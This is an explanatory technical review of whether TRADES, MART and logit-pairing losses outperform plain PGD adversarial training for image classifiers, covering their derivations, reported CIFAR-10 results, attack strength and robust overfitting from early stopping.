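# Do TRADES, MART and other adversarial training losses beat plain PGD training under matched settings?

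## Adversarial training and how its results are measured

Adversarial training trains a neural network, most often an image classifier, to resist small input changes chosen by an attacker to make it fail. The network trains on altered copies of its training images, and a search procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), looks for new alterations at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that later work uses as its baseline, PGD-AT. Many papers have since kept the procedure and replaced the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and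 altered images. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, proposed MART, which weights a similar penalty more heavily on images the network gets wrong.

Both methods set records when they appeared, but it is hard to tell from the published tables how much of the improvement came from the new losses and how much from other changes. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues list TRADES at 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues at 47.04%. The two networks share an architecture, but *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods, found that they were trained differently. TRADES stopped at epoch 76 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), one epoch after the learning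 rate dropped, while the older network trained for 200 epochs. The attacks used in training also differed, with ten steps for TRADES and seven for the older network. These differences account for an unknown part of the nearly ten-point gap.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

A classifier gives every class a score $g_k(x)$ and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose it labels an image $x$ correctly as class $c$. An adversarial example, in the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a second image $z$ with

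$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

In other words, the classifier gets $z$ wrong, $z$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and $z$ is still a legitimate image. The choice of distance and radius $\epsilon$ defines what the attacker may do, and is called the threat model. Nearly all the results in dispute use the L-infinity distance, $\max_i |z_i - x_i|$, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Under this threat model, the attacker may change every number in the image, each by at most $\epsilon$.

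The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of which form the test set. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all, stored on a scale from 0 to 255. The standard radius is 8/255, which lets an attack change every value at once by up to 8, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The picture still looks much the same to a person. Some papers, including the TRADES paper, use a radius of 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255, and Croce and Hein list those models separately.

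### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images and labels. In PGD-AT the loss $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 2.30 when it is 10%.

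The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage, which is just what an attacker does. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the loss at this worst point comes down. Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, and PGD stands in for the exact answer. It starts from a random perturbation within the radius and repeats one step:

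$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\Big).$$

The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every number by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects any perturbation that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity distance, this means clipping each number in the perturbation to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*).

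With a radius of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a random start might perturb a colour value of 100 by +5. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the perturbation to +7 and the colour value to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the next step raises the perturbation to +9, which is outside the radius, so the projection brings it back to +8. If the gradient then becomes negative because the other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the perturbation to +6. The attack also keeps every colour value between 0 and 255. For example, a colour value of 3 with a perturbation of −8 would give −5, so the attack sets it to 0.

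After the last PGD step, training treats the perturbation as a constant, computes the cross-entropy on the altered image and updates the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at a true inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. They concede that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, since common network layers are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so they rely on the observation that the loss falls steadily in training. To examine the inner problem, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD rarely stops at an unusually poor maximum, though they note that it does not rule out isolated higher maxima that gradient search never reaches.

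The original CIFAR-10 network was trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255. Ten steps of that size are now usual, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses them in its CIFAR-scale runs. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. This is probably one reason papers often copy a rival method's reported results instead of retraining it.

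### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and what an attack can miss

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered each image, and the figure means little unless the attack is named. For example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM (an attack with a single gradient step), 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

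Attacks with 20 PGD steps can still differ in step size. Zhang and colleagues report 47.04% for the Mądry model under a 20-step attack with a step size of 0.003, less than half the 2/255 used for the 45.8% result. Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% for the Mądry model with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

These figures can only err on one side. An image is truly robust if no perturbation within the radius changes the classifier's answer. An attack that finds such a perturbation has proved that the image is not robust, while an attack that fails has proved nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turn this into a definition. They write $L(\theta)$ for the true adversarial risk,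 the average loss under the worst perturbation, and $\hat{L}(\theta,f)$ for the average loss under a particular attack $f$. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta,f) \ge 0.$$

If the loss counts mistakes, measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus obscurity. So when a loss variant beats PGD-AT by two points under some attack, those two points are the difference in true robust accuracy plus the difference in obscurity, and a new loss can raise either one.

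Obscurity can be very large. Using stronger attacks, some of which needed no gradients, Uesato and colleagues cut accuracy under attack from 75% to under 10% for one published CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to zero for a defence on the larger ImageNet dataset. PGD-AT stayed at roughly 47%.

Gradient masking is the most common way for a model to become hard to attack without being robust. PGD uses the gradient to determine which way to move each pixel. If the gradient is close to zero, dominated by noise or pointing in an unhelpful direction, the attack fails, and the evaluation counts the image as robust even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) stresses that a defender can cause gradient masking unintentionally.

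Croce and Hein give an example in which PGD fails because the network is overconfident. When the network puts nearly all its probability on the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny, and the computer may round it to zero. They took a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem and divided its raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, and PGD began to work. Their improved version of PGD, still using cross-entropy, left that model at 79.67% robust accuracy, while the full AutoAttack ensemble left it at 40.22%. Changing the training loss can easily change how confident a network is, so PGD may overestimate robustness more for one loss than for another.

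### The training recipe

The recipe is everything in training except the objective. The table lists its main parts. The ranges for weight decay, schedule and batch size come from the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues tabulated, all trained on CIFAR-10.

| Part | What it does | How practice varies |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Sets the architecture and the number of weights | From the small ResNet-18 to wide residual networks with up to 267 million weights |
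| Weight decay | Pulls the weights towards zero at each update | 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the updates and when they shrink | 30 to 300 epochs, with sudden drops or a smooth decline |
| Batch size | Sets how many images go into one update | 32 to 256 |
| Batch-normalisation mode | Decides whether the layers that rescale the network's internal signals use the current batch's statistics ("train") or stored averages ("eval") while PGD crafts training examples | "Eval" in TRADES, "train" in the PGD-AT code of Mądry and colleagues and of Rice and colleagues |
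| Checkpoint selection | Decides which saved copy of the weights goes to the final test | The last copy, one from a fixed early epoch, or the best on held-out images |

Checkpoint selection can affect the reported result because robust accuracy on test images can fall as training continues, an effect known as robust overfitting. Only two of the 21 methods stopped training early, and one of them was TRADES.

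A comparison has matched settings when every method uses the same training recipe and is evaluated with the same attack, so that only the objective differs. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) come close to this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. When training on CIFAR-10 alone, they use one wide residual network architecture, 200 epochs, batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005 by default. During training they measure robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 images held out from both training and test data, and they keep the best checkpoint. They train two networks per setting, choose between them on the same held-out images, and then run a much stronger combination of attacks on the full test set. Ten repeats of the PGD-AT baseline varied by about ±0.23 points, which gives a rough idea of the smallest gap a single run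 can detect.

The definition is ambiguous because the search for a perturbation could count as part of the objective or part of the recipe. PGD-AT searches for the perturbation that raises the cross-entropy, while TRADES, in its original form, searches for the one that pushes the clean and perturbed predictions furthest apart. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) treats the search as part of the recipe and gives both losses the same ten-step attack, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses ordinary PGD-10 as the general rule but lets TRADES keep its own search. Either choice is defensible. Using the same attack isolates the formula that updates the weights, while letting TRADES keep its own search compares the methods as people use them.

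Penalty weights raise a similar difficulty because PGD-AT has none to tune. Both 2026 papers use a weight of 6 for TRADES, but for MART *Robust Alignment* uses 6 and the canaries paper uses 5. A shared recipe may also favor PGD-AT if researchers tuned it on PGD-AT, so a matched comparison under one recipe is stronger evidence when the result holds under another.

### Three views of the gains

Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES from a bound on robust error and attribute the improvement they measured to the method. Zou and colleagues also think the objective matters, and argue that training should treat misclassified images differently. Rice and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the training recipe, because they found that plain PGD-AT matches the reported TRADES result when they keep its best checkpoint. Using a common recipe and stronger attacks, Gowal and colleagues still find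 a small advantage for TRADES, but no consistent one for MART.

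## The case that the training objective matters

PGD-AT compares the network's prediction on an altered image only with the true label. Researchers who proposed new losses think it is also useful to measure how far that prediction has moved from the one on the clean image. Their losses penalize this movement, but differ in how they measure it and which images the penalty affects most. Logit pairing, from 2018, was an early version of the idea.

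### Logit pairing, the forerunner

Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, took the usual cost of adversarial training, $J$, and added a penalty on the distance between the logits of each clean image $x_i$ and those of its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$J(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|_2^2 .$$

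Here $m$ is the number of images in a batch and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Adversarial training teaches the network only that an altered image keeps its label. The pairing term also ties each altered image to the original it came from.

On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy with pairing and 3.9% without it, at a radius of 16/255. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that each was designed to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. Robust accuracy rose less on two easier datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN (house numbers).

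The ImageNet result did not hold under longer attacks. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on the released model for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6% under targeted attacks and 0.1% under untargeted ones. Kannan and colleagues accepted this in private correspondence, but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training objective. In the version they analysed, cross-entropy applied only to clean images and adversarial images appeared only in the penalty, so training no longer minimised the loss at the worst point within the radius.

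Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method more fairly by combining it with adversarial training, as Kannan and colleagues had recommended. They trained some networks on an even mix of clean and adversarial images and others on adversarial images only, each with and without pairing. The table gives robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, which used 200 or 400 steps and up to 10,000 random restarts on 1,000 test images.

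| Dataset | Training images | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half adversarial | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All adversarial | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 16/255 | Half adversarial | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 16/255 | All adversarial | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half adversarial | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All adversarial | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped when half the training images were clean. When all of them were adversarial, as in PGD-AT, it made almost no difference on two datasets and reduced robustness somewhat on MNIST. Kannan and colleagues used the half-and-half mix as their baseline, so even a sounder evaluation would have shown a gain only over a modified form of PGD-AT. Mosbach and colleagues add that the remaining gains might come from a distorted loss surface rather than real robustness. *Improved Adversarial Robustness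 via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses pairing as one of several ways to restrain the logits, which suggests that the comparison between clean and altered images may not be what produces the gains.

### How Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES

Zhang and colleagues give the penalty a theoretical basis. They start with two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a network that computes a single score $f(x)$, whose sign is the network's answer. For an image $X$ with label $Y$, the answer is right when $f(X)Y > 0$. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the probability of a wrong answer on a clean image. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the probability of a wrong answer on at least one image within the radius. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that the clean answer is right but the decision boundary, where the score is zero, lies within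 the radius.

A clean image lies within its own radius, so every natural error is also a robust error. Any other robust error starts from a right answer that an attacker can overturn, which makes it a boundary error. Therefore

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

A toy problem shows why someone might weight the two parts separately. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input across a flip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

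Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes gives no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound built from a surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the hinge loss $\phi(\alpha)=\max(1-\alpha,0)$. Their main assumption is that $\phi$ is classification-calibrated. This means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. An earlier theorem then bounds the natural error:

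$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss on clean images, and the stars mark the lowest values any classifier can reach. The function $\psi$ depends only on $\phi$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so the excess natural error never exceeds the excess hinge loss.

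The boundary error needs two more steps:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \mathbf{1}\{f(X)f(X')<0\} \le \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(\beta f(X)f(X')\big),$$

where $X'$ ranges over the images within the radius. The middle expression counts every image near the boundary, including images that the network already gets wrong. The last step replaces the count with $\phi$, which is at least 1 whenever the two scores have opposite signs. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem:

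$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X'} \phi\big(\beta f(X)f(X')\big).$$

It holds for any data distribution, any measurable score function and any $\beta > 0$, provided that $\phi$ is calibrated, never negative and at least 1 at zero. (The paper writes $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.)

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this kind exists in general. For surrogates that shrink to zero as the score grows, they construct a distribution, a classifier and a weight for which the two sides of the bound are nearly equal. This worst-case result doesn't establish how tight the bound is for photographs. They measured the gap between the two sides on a simple task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 3 in MNIST, and found values of 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they describe as very small.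 But the robust error in those runs was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the true value.

PGD-AT also minimises an upper bound on the robust error, because its loss is high whenever the network misclassifies an altered image. Zhang and colleagues say this bound "might not be tight" in complex problems and may not capture the trade-off between the two errors. That is a reasonable motivation for a new loss, but the theorem doesn't compare the two bounds on the same network, so experiments are needed to find out whether TRADES trains more robust networks.

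### From the theorem to the loss in use

The theorem suggests minimising the surrogate loss on clean images plus the penalty $\phi(\beta f(X)f(X'))$ at its worst point. Zhang and colleagues already simplify here, because they drop $\psi^{-1}$ and rely on the choice of $\beta$ to make up for it. The larger departure comes with more than two classes, when there is no single score whose sign could change. They replace $\phi$ with cross-entropy and move $\beta$ outside the penalty as an ordinary multiplier, and they call this extension a heuristic. In the form that later papers use, with $p(x)$ for the vector of class probabilities, the loss is

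$$\ell_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they separate. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a cross-entropy between the predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. The entropy doesn't depend on $x'$, so both forms give the same search for a perturbation, but their weight updates differ. The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the altered image first.

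TRADES starts the PGD search from a copy of the image with a little random noise added (standard deviation 0.001). At the clean image, the two predictions are identical, so the penalty is at its minimum and PGD has no gradient to follow.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues stress on their code page that the penalty should use a classification-calibrated loss, unlike the squared distance in logit pairing. The proof of the upper bound only partly supports this, because it uses calibration for the clean-image term, while for the penalty it needs only that $\phi$ is at least 1 when the signs differ. Kannan and colleagues had tried a KL penalty on MNIST, in both directions, and found that logit pairing consistently did better. Their test came before the stronger attacks on logit pairing, so it is weak evidence against KL, but it shows that the choice was not obvious.

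The TRADES penalty does not use the true label, so it can use unlabelled images, and this can also change how training behaves. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that when the training labels were completely random, TRADES still converged, while PGD-AT had unstable gradients. This is good evidence that the two objectives differ in practice, but the paper also notes that they behave similarly with true labels, which is the case that matters for robust accuracy.

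### MART and misclassified images

Zhang and colleagues define boundary error to cover only images that the network classifies correctly. The penalty also affects misclassified images, but only because the proof uses a looser bound. Zou and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from an experiment, finding that the penalty helps most on misclassified images.

The MART paper first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, using ten steps and a radius of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The paper then took the 13% it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly, and retrained the same network several times, each time treating one of these two sets differently. It measured robust accuracy on the test set with a 20-step PGD attack and compared the results with standard PGD-AT.

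| Change to one set | Effect when applied to misclassified images | Effect when applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the clean images without perturbing them | Robust accuracy drops drastically | Slight drop |
| Perturb them with the one-step FGSM attack | Almost no change | Robust accuracy falls |
| Add a KL penalty to their loss | Significant improvement | Smaller improvement |

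Zou and colleagues conclude that for misclassified images, the form of the loss matters much more than the strength of the training attack. The experiment supports the idea that these images play a special role, but it doesn't show that misclassification is the cause. The two sets of images were equal in size but not in difficulty, and images that the network classifies correctly by a narrow margin might have given similar results to the misclassified ones. A third set made up of such images would have helped to separate the two explanations.

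The MART loss follows from this result. For a correctly classified image, Zou and colleagues count one error if the altered image $\hat{x}$ gets a wrong answer. For a misclassified image they add a second error if the answer on $\hat{x}$ differs from the answer on the clean image. They then replace each count with a smooth function:

$$\ell_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(\hat{x}),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big),$$

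$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(\hat{x}),y\big) = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big).$$

BCE (boosted cross-entropy) is the PGD-AT loss plus a term that grows as the strongest wrong class becomes more probable. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ replaces a yes-or-no test for misclassification. It is close to 0 when the network classifies an image correctly with high confidence and close to 1 when it gives the true class little probability. Like PGD-AT, MART finds $\hat{x}$ by maximising cross-entropy, and Zou and colleagues saw no benefit from maximising KL instead.

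MART has no separate loss on clean images. The clean prediction affects the loss only through the KL divergence and the weight on that divergence, so the network can also lower this weighted penalty by giving the true class more probability on the clean image.

### The three losses on the same predictions

Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and frogs. For one photograph it gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and after an attack these become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all three methods use this perturbation, although TRADES would normally search for its own. The KL divergence is

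$$0.60\log\tfrac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.30\log\tfrac{0.30}{0.15} + 0.10\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.45} \approx 0.3008,$$

and with a weight of 6 the TRADES penalty is 1.805.

If the photograph shows a cat, the network was right before the attack and wrong after it. The PGD-AT loss is $-\log 0.40 = 0.916$. The TRADES loss is $-\log 0.60 + 1.805 = 2.316$. For MART, the boosted cross-entropy is $-\log 0.40 - \log(1-0.45) = 1.514$. MART also multiplies the 1.805 penalty by $1-0.60=0.40$, which gives 0.722, so the total is 2.236.

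If the network gives the same probabilities for a photograph of a dog, it was already wrong before the attack. The table also includes a third case, a dog that the network misclassifies in exactly the same way with and without the attack.

| Photograph | Clean prediction (cat, dog, frog) | Prediction under attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, right until attacked | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.916 | 2.316 | 2.236 |
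| Dog, wrong from the start | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 1.897 | 3.009 | 3.758 |
| Dog, wrong and unmoved | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 1.897 | 1.897 | 2.495 |

PGD-AT gives both dogs the same loss because it depends only on the true class's probability under attack. TRADES gives a much higher loss to the dog whose prediction changed under attack. The TRADES penalty is the same for that dog and the cat, so the difference of 0.693 between their losses comes entirely from the loss on the clean images.

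In MART, the penalty rises from 0.722 for the cat to 1.263 for the dog for the same movement, because the network gave the dog's true class less probability. Zou and colleagues wanted this extra emphasis on misclassified images. The emphasis is weaker in the total loss, which is about 1.7 times as large for the dog as for the cat under MART and 2.1 times under PGD-AT, because plain cross-entropy already puts a lot of weight on images that the network gets wrong. MART does emphasize these images more than TRADES, where the ratio is 1.3.

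### What Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, at a radius of 0.031. Training used ten attack steps of size 0.007, batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. With $\beta = 6$, the network reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20. A 1,000-step attack lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%. With $\beta = 1$, clean accuracy was 88.64% and robust accuracy was 49.14%.

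The table lists PGD-AT at 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain this network. In their appendix, they attribute the row to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who tested nine published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and reported a rounded 47% for this one. The clean accuracy matches the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues had published.

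The older network has a natural error of 12.70% and a boundary error of about 40.26%, while TRADES with $\beta = 6$ has 15.08% and 28.31%. Its natural error is about 2.4 points higher and its boundary error 12 points lower, which is the kind of trade-off Zhang and colleagues designed the loss to make. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES beats the older network by 1.3 points on clean accuracy and 2.1 points on robust accuracy.

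Zhang and colleagues did train their own PGD-AT network with the same architecture, but used it only for black-box tests, in which the attacker works from another network's gradients. It had 85.49% clean accuracy and 47.66% under PGD-20. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ beats this retrained baseline by 8.95 points under PGD-20, only slightly less than the 9.57 points in the main table. They do not say at which epoch they stopped training the baseline, so the comparison still falls short of matched settings.

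The black-box tests add little evidence that the training objective matters. When the attack came from an ordinarily trained network, TRADES scored 87.60% and PGD-AT 84.39%. But the TRADES network was the one with $\beta = 1$, and its clean accuracy was 3.15 points higher than PGD-AT's, which accounts for nearly all of the 3.21-point lead.

A less prominent row in the main table is better evidence for the objective. Zhang and colleagues retrained a network with an earlier loss by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, whose regularisation term compares the prediction on the altered image with the true label. They kept the architecture, batch size, learning rate, attack steps and step size the same as for TRADES. The network's clean accuracy of 85.25% was similar to that of TRADES, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was 45.89%, more than ten points lower. This suggests that comparing the prediction on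 the altered image with the prediction on the clean image, rather than with the true label, is useful in itself. The evidence is weaker because the paper does not state how they chose the checkpoint or the weight of the older loss's penalty.

On MNIST, TRADES was only slightly more accurate than PGD-AT under a 40-step attack. It reached 96.07%, compared with 96.01% for a PGD-AT network that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves. TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. The competition had 1,995 submissions, and entrants could choose their own networks and training recipes, so the win doesn't show how much the loss contributed.

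The PGD attack overestimated the robustness of the main network, whose accuracy later fell to 53.08% under AutoAttack, according to the code page. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines such overestimation more generally.

### What Zou and colleagues reported for MART

Zou and colleagues first tested the parts of MART on ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, with a penalty weight of 6. Removing the KL term, the misclassification factor or both lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered it substantially. Part of MART's gain therefore comes from the boosted term, which doesn't depend on whether the clean image was misclassified. The KL term helped mainly after epoch 80, when it reduced overfitting. MART also beat TRADES at every penalty weight they tried, from 0.5 to 50.

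Zou and colleagues then compared complete methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. In their table for the smaller network, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20 (83.07% clean), TRADES 50.25% (82.90% clean) and PGD-AT 47.55% (84.44% clean). The PGD-AT figures appear to come from their own training run. They probably copied the two TRADES figures from Zhang and colleagues, whose published averages for ResNet-18, with $\beta = 4$ and a radius of 0.031, match to two decimals. However, the same row includes results for other attacks that Zhang and colleagues had not reported for that network.

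The training settings for these comparisons were also unusual. The stated weight decay is 0.0035, seven times the top of the usual range (0.0005), and the initial learning rate is 0.01. The earlier tests of the separate parts of the loss used a weight decay of 0.0002 and an initial learning rate of 0.1.

The largest comparison used WRN-34-10. The table below includes a second attack, CW, which uses PGD to maximise a loss based on the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy that any checkpoint reached during training, and "last" is the robust accuracy at the end of training.

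| Method | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

The PGD-AT row seems to combine two sources. Its clean accuracy and its 56.10% under FGSM match the figures Mądry and colleagues published for their own network. The PGD-20 results differ from theirs, since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% and did not report best and last checkpoints separately. Zou and colleagues must have retrained PGD-AT for at least the PGD-20 columns, so the row's clean and robust accuracies may come from different networks.

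Zou and colleagues also found MART more robust than RST when both used extra unlabelled images. RST guesses labels for the extra images and then trains with the TRADES loss. With 500,000 extra images and a WRN-28-10 network, MART reached 65.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack and RST reached 63.10%. With 100,000 extra images and a WRN-34-8 network, MART reached 61.88% and RST reached 59.60%. MART had lower clean accuracy in both cases, by 3.4 and 1.6 points.

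Zou and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking by checking that PGD-20 was stronger than the one-step attack and that attacks with full access to the network were stronger than black-box ones. They also ran SPSA, which needs no gradients, and found it no stronger than PGD. These checks were sensible in 2020, but stronger attacks later removed much of MART's lead.

Zou and colleagues put MART's improvement over PGD-AT at 8 points, which is the gap between the last checkpoints under PGD-20. The gap between the best checkpoints is 5.9 points under PGD-20 and 3.9 under CW. MART's lead over TRADES under PGD-20 falls from 4.2 points to 2.2 when both methods use their best checkpoint. For every method in the table, the best checkpoint under PGD-20 and CW came at epoch 76, right after the first drop in the learning rate. Zou and colleagues also note that the robust accuracy Zhang and colleagues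 published for TRADES was the best figure reached during training.

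## The case that early stopping accounts for the gains

On every dataset they tried, Rice and colleagues found the kind of decline that Zou and colleagues recorded after epoch 76. They conclude that early stopping, which here means keeping the best checkpoint, can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training on its own.

They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so lower is better. The 56.61% robust accuracy published for TRADES is a robust error of 43.4%.

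### Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network with PGD-AT for 200 epochs, using ten attack steps of size 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising.

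Clean accuracy rose slightly during this decline, with clean error falling from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. A researcher who watched only clean accuracy would therefore have kept training.

Rice, Wong and Kolter's 2020 code release, *robust overfitting*, includes training logs that show the pattern epoch by epoch. The table covers one ResNet-18 run in which the learning rate drops once, at epoch 60. The attack is PGD-10 throughout.

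| Epoch | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59, just before the drop | 46.0% | 47.2% | 73.4% |
| 64, the best checkpoint | 56.3% | 52.6% | 81.1% |
| 109, the last checkpoint | 63.9% | 48.1% | 83.3% |

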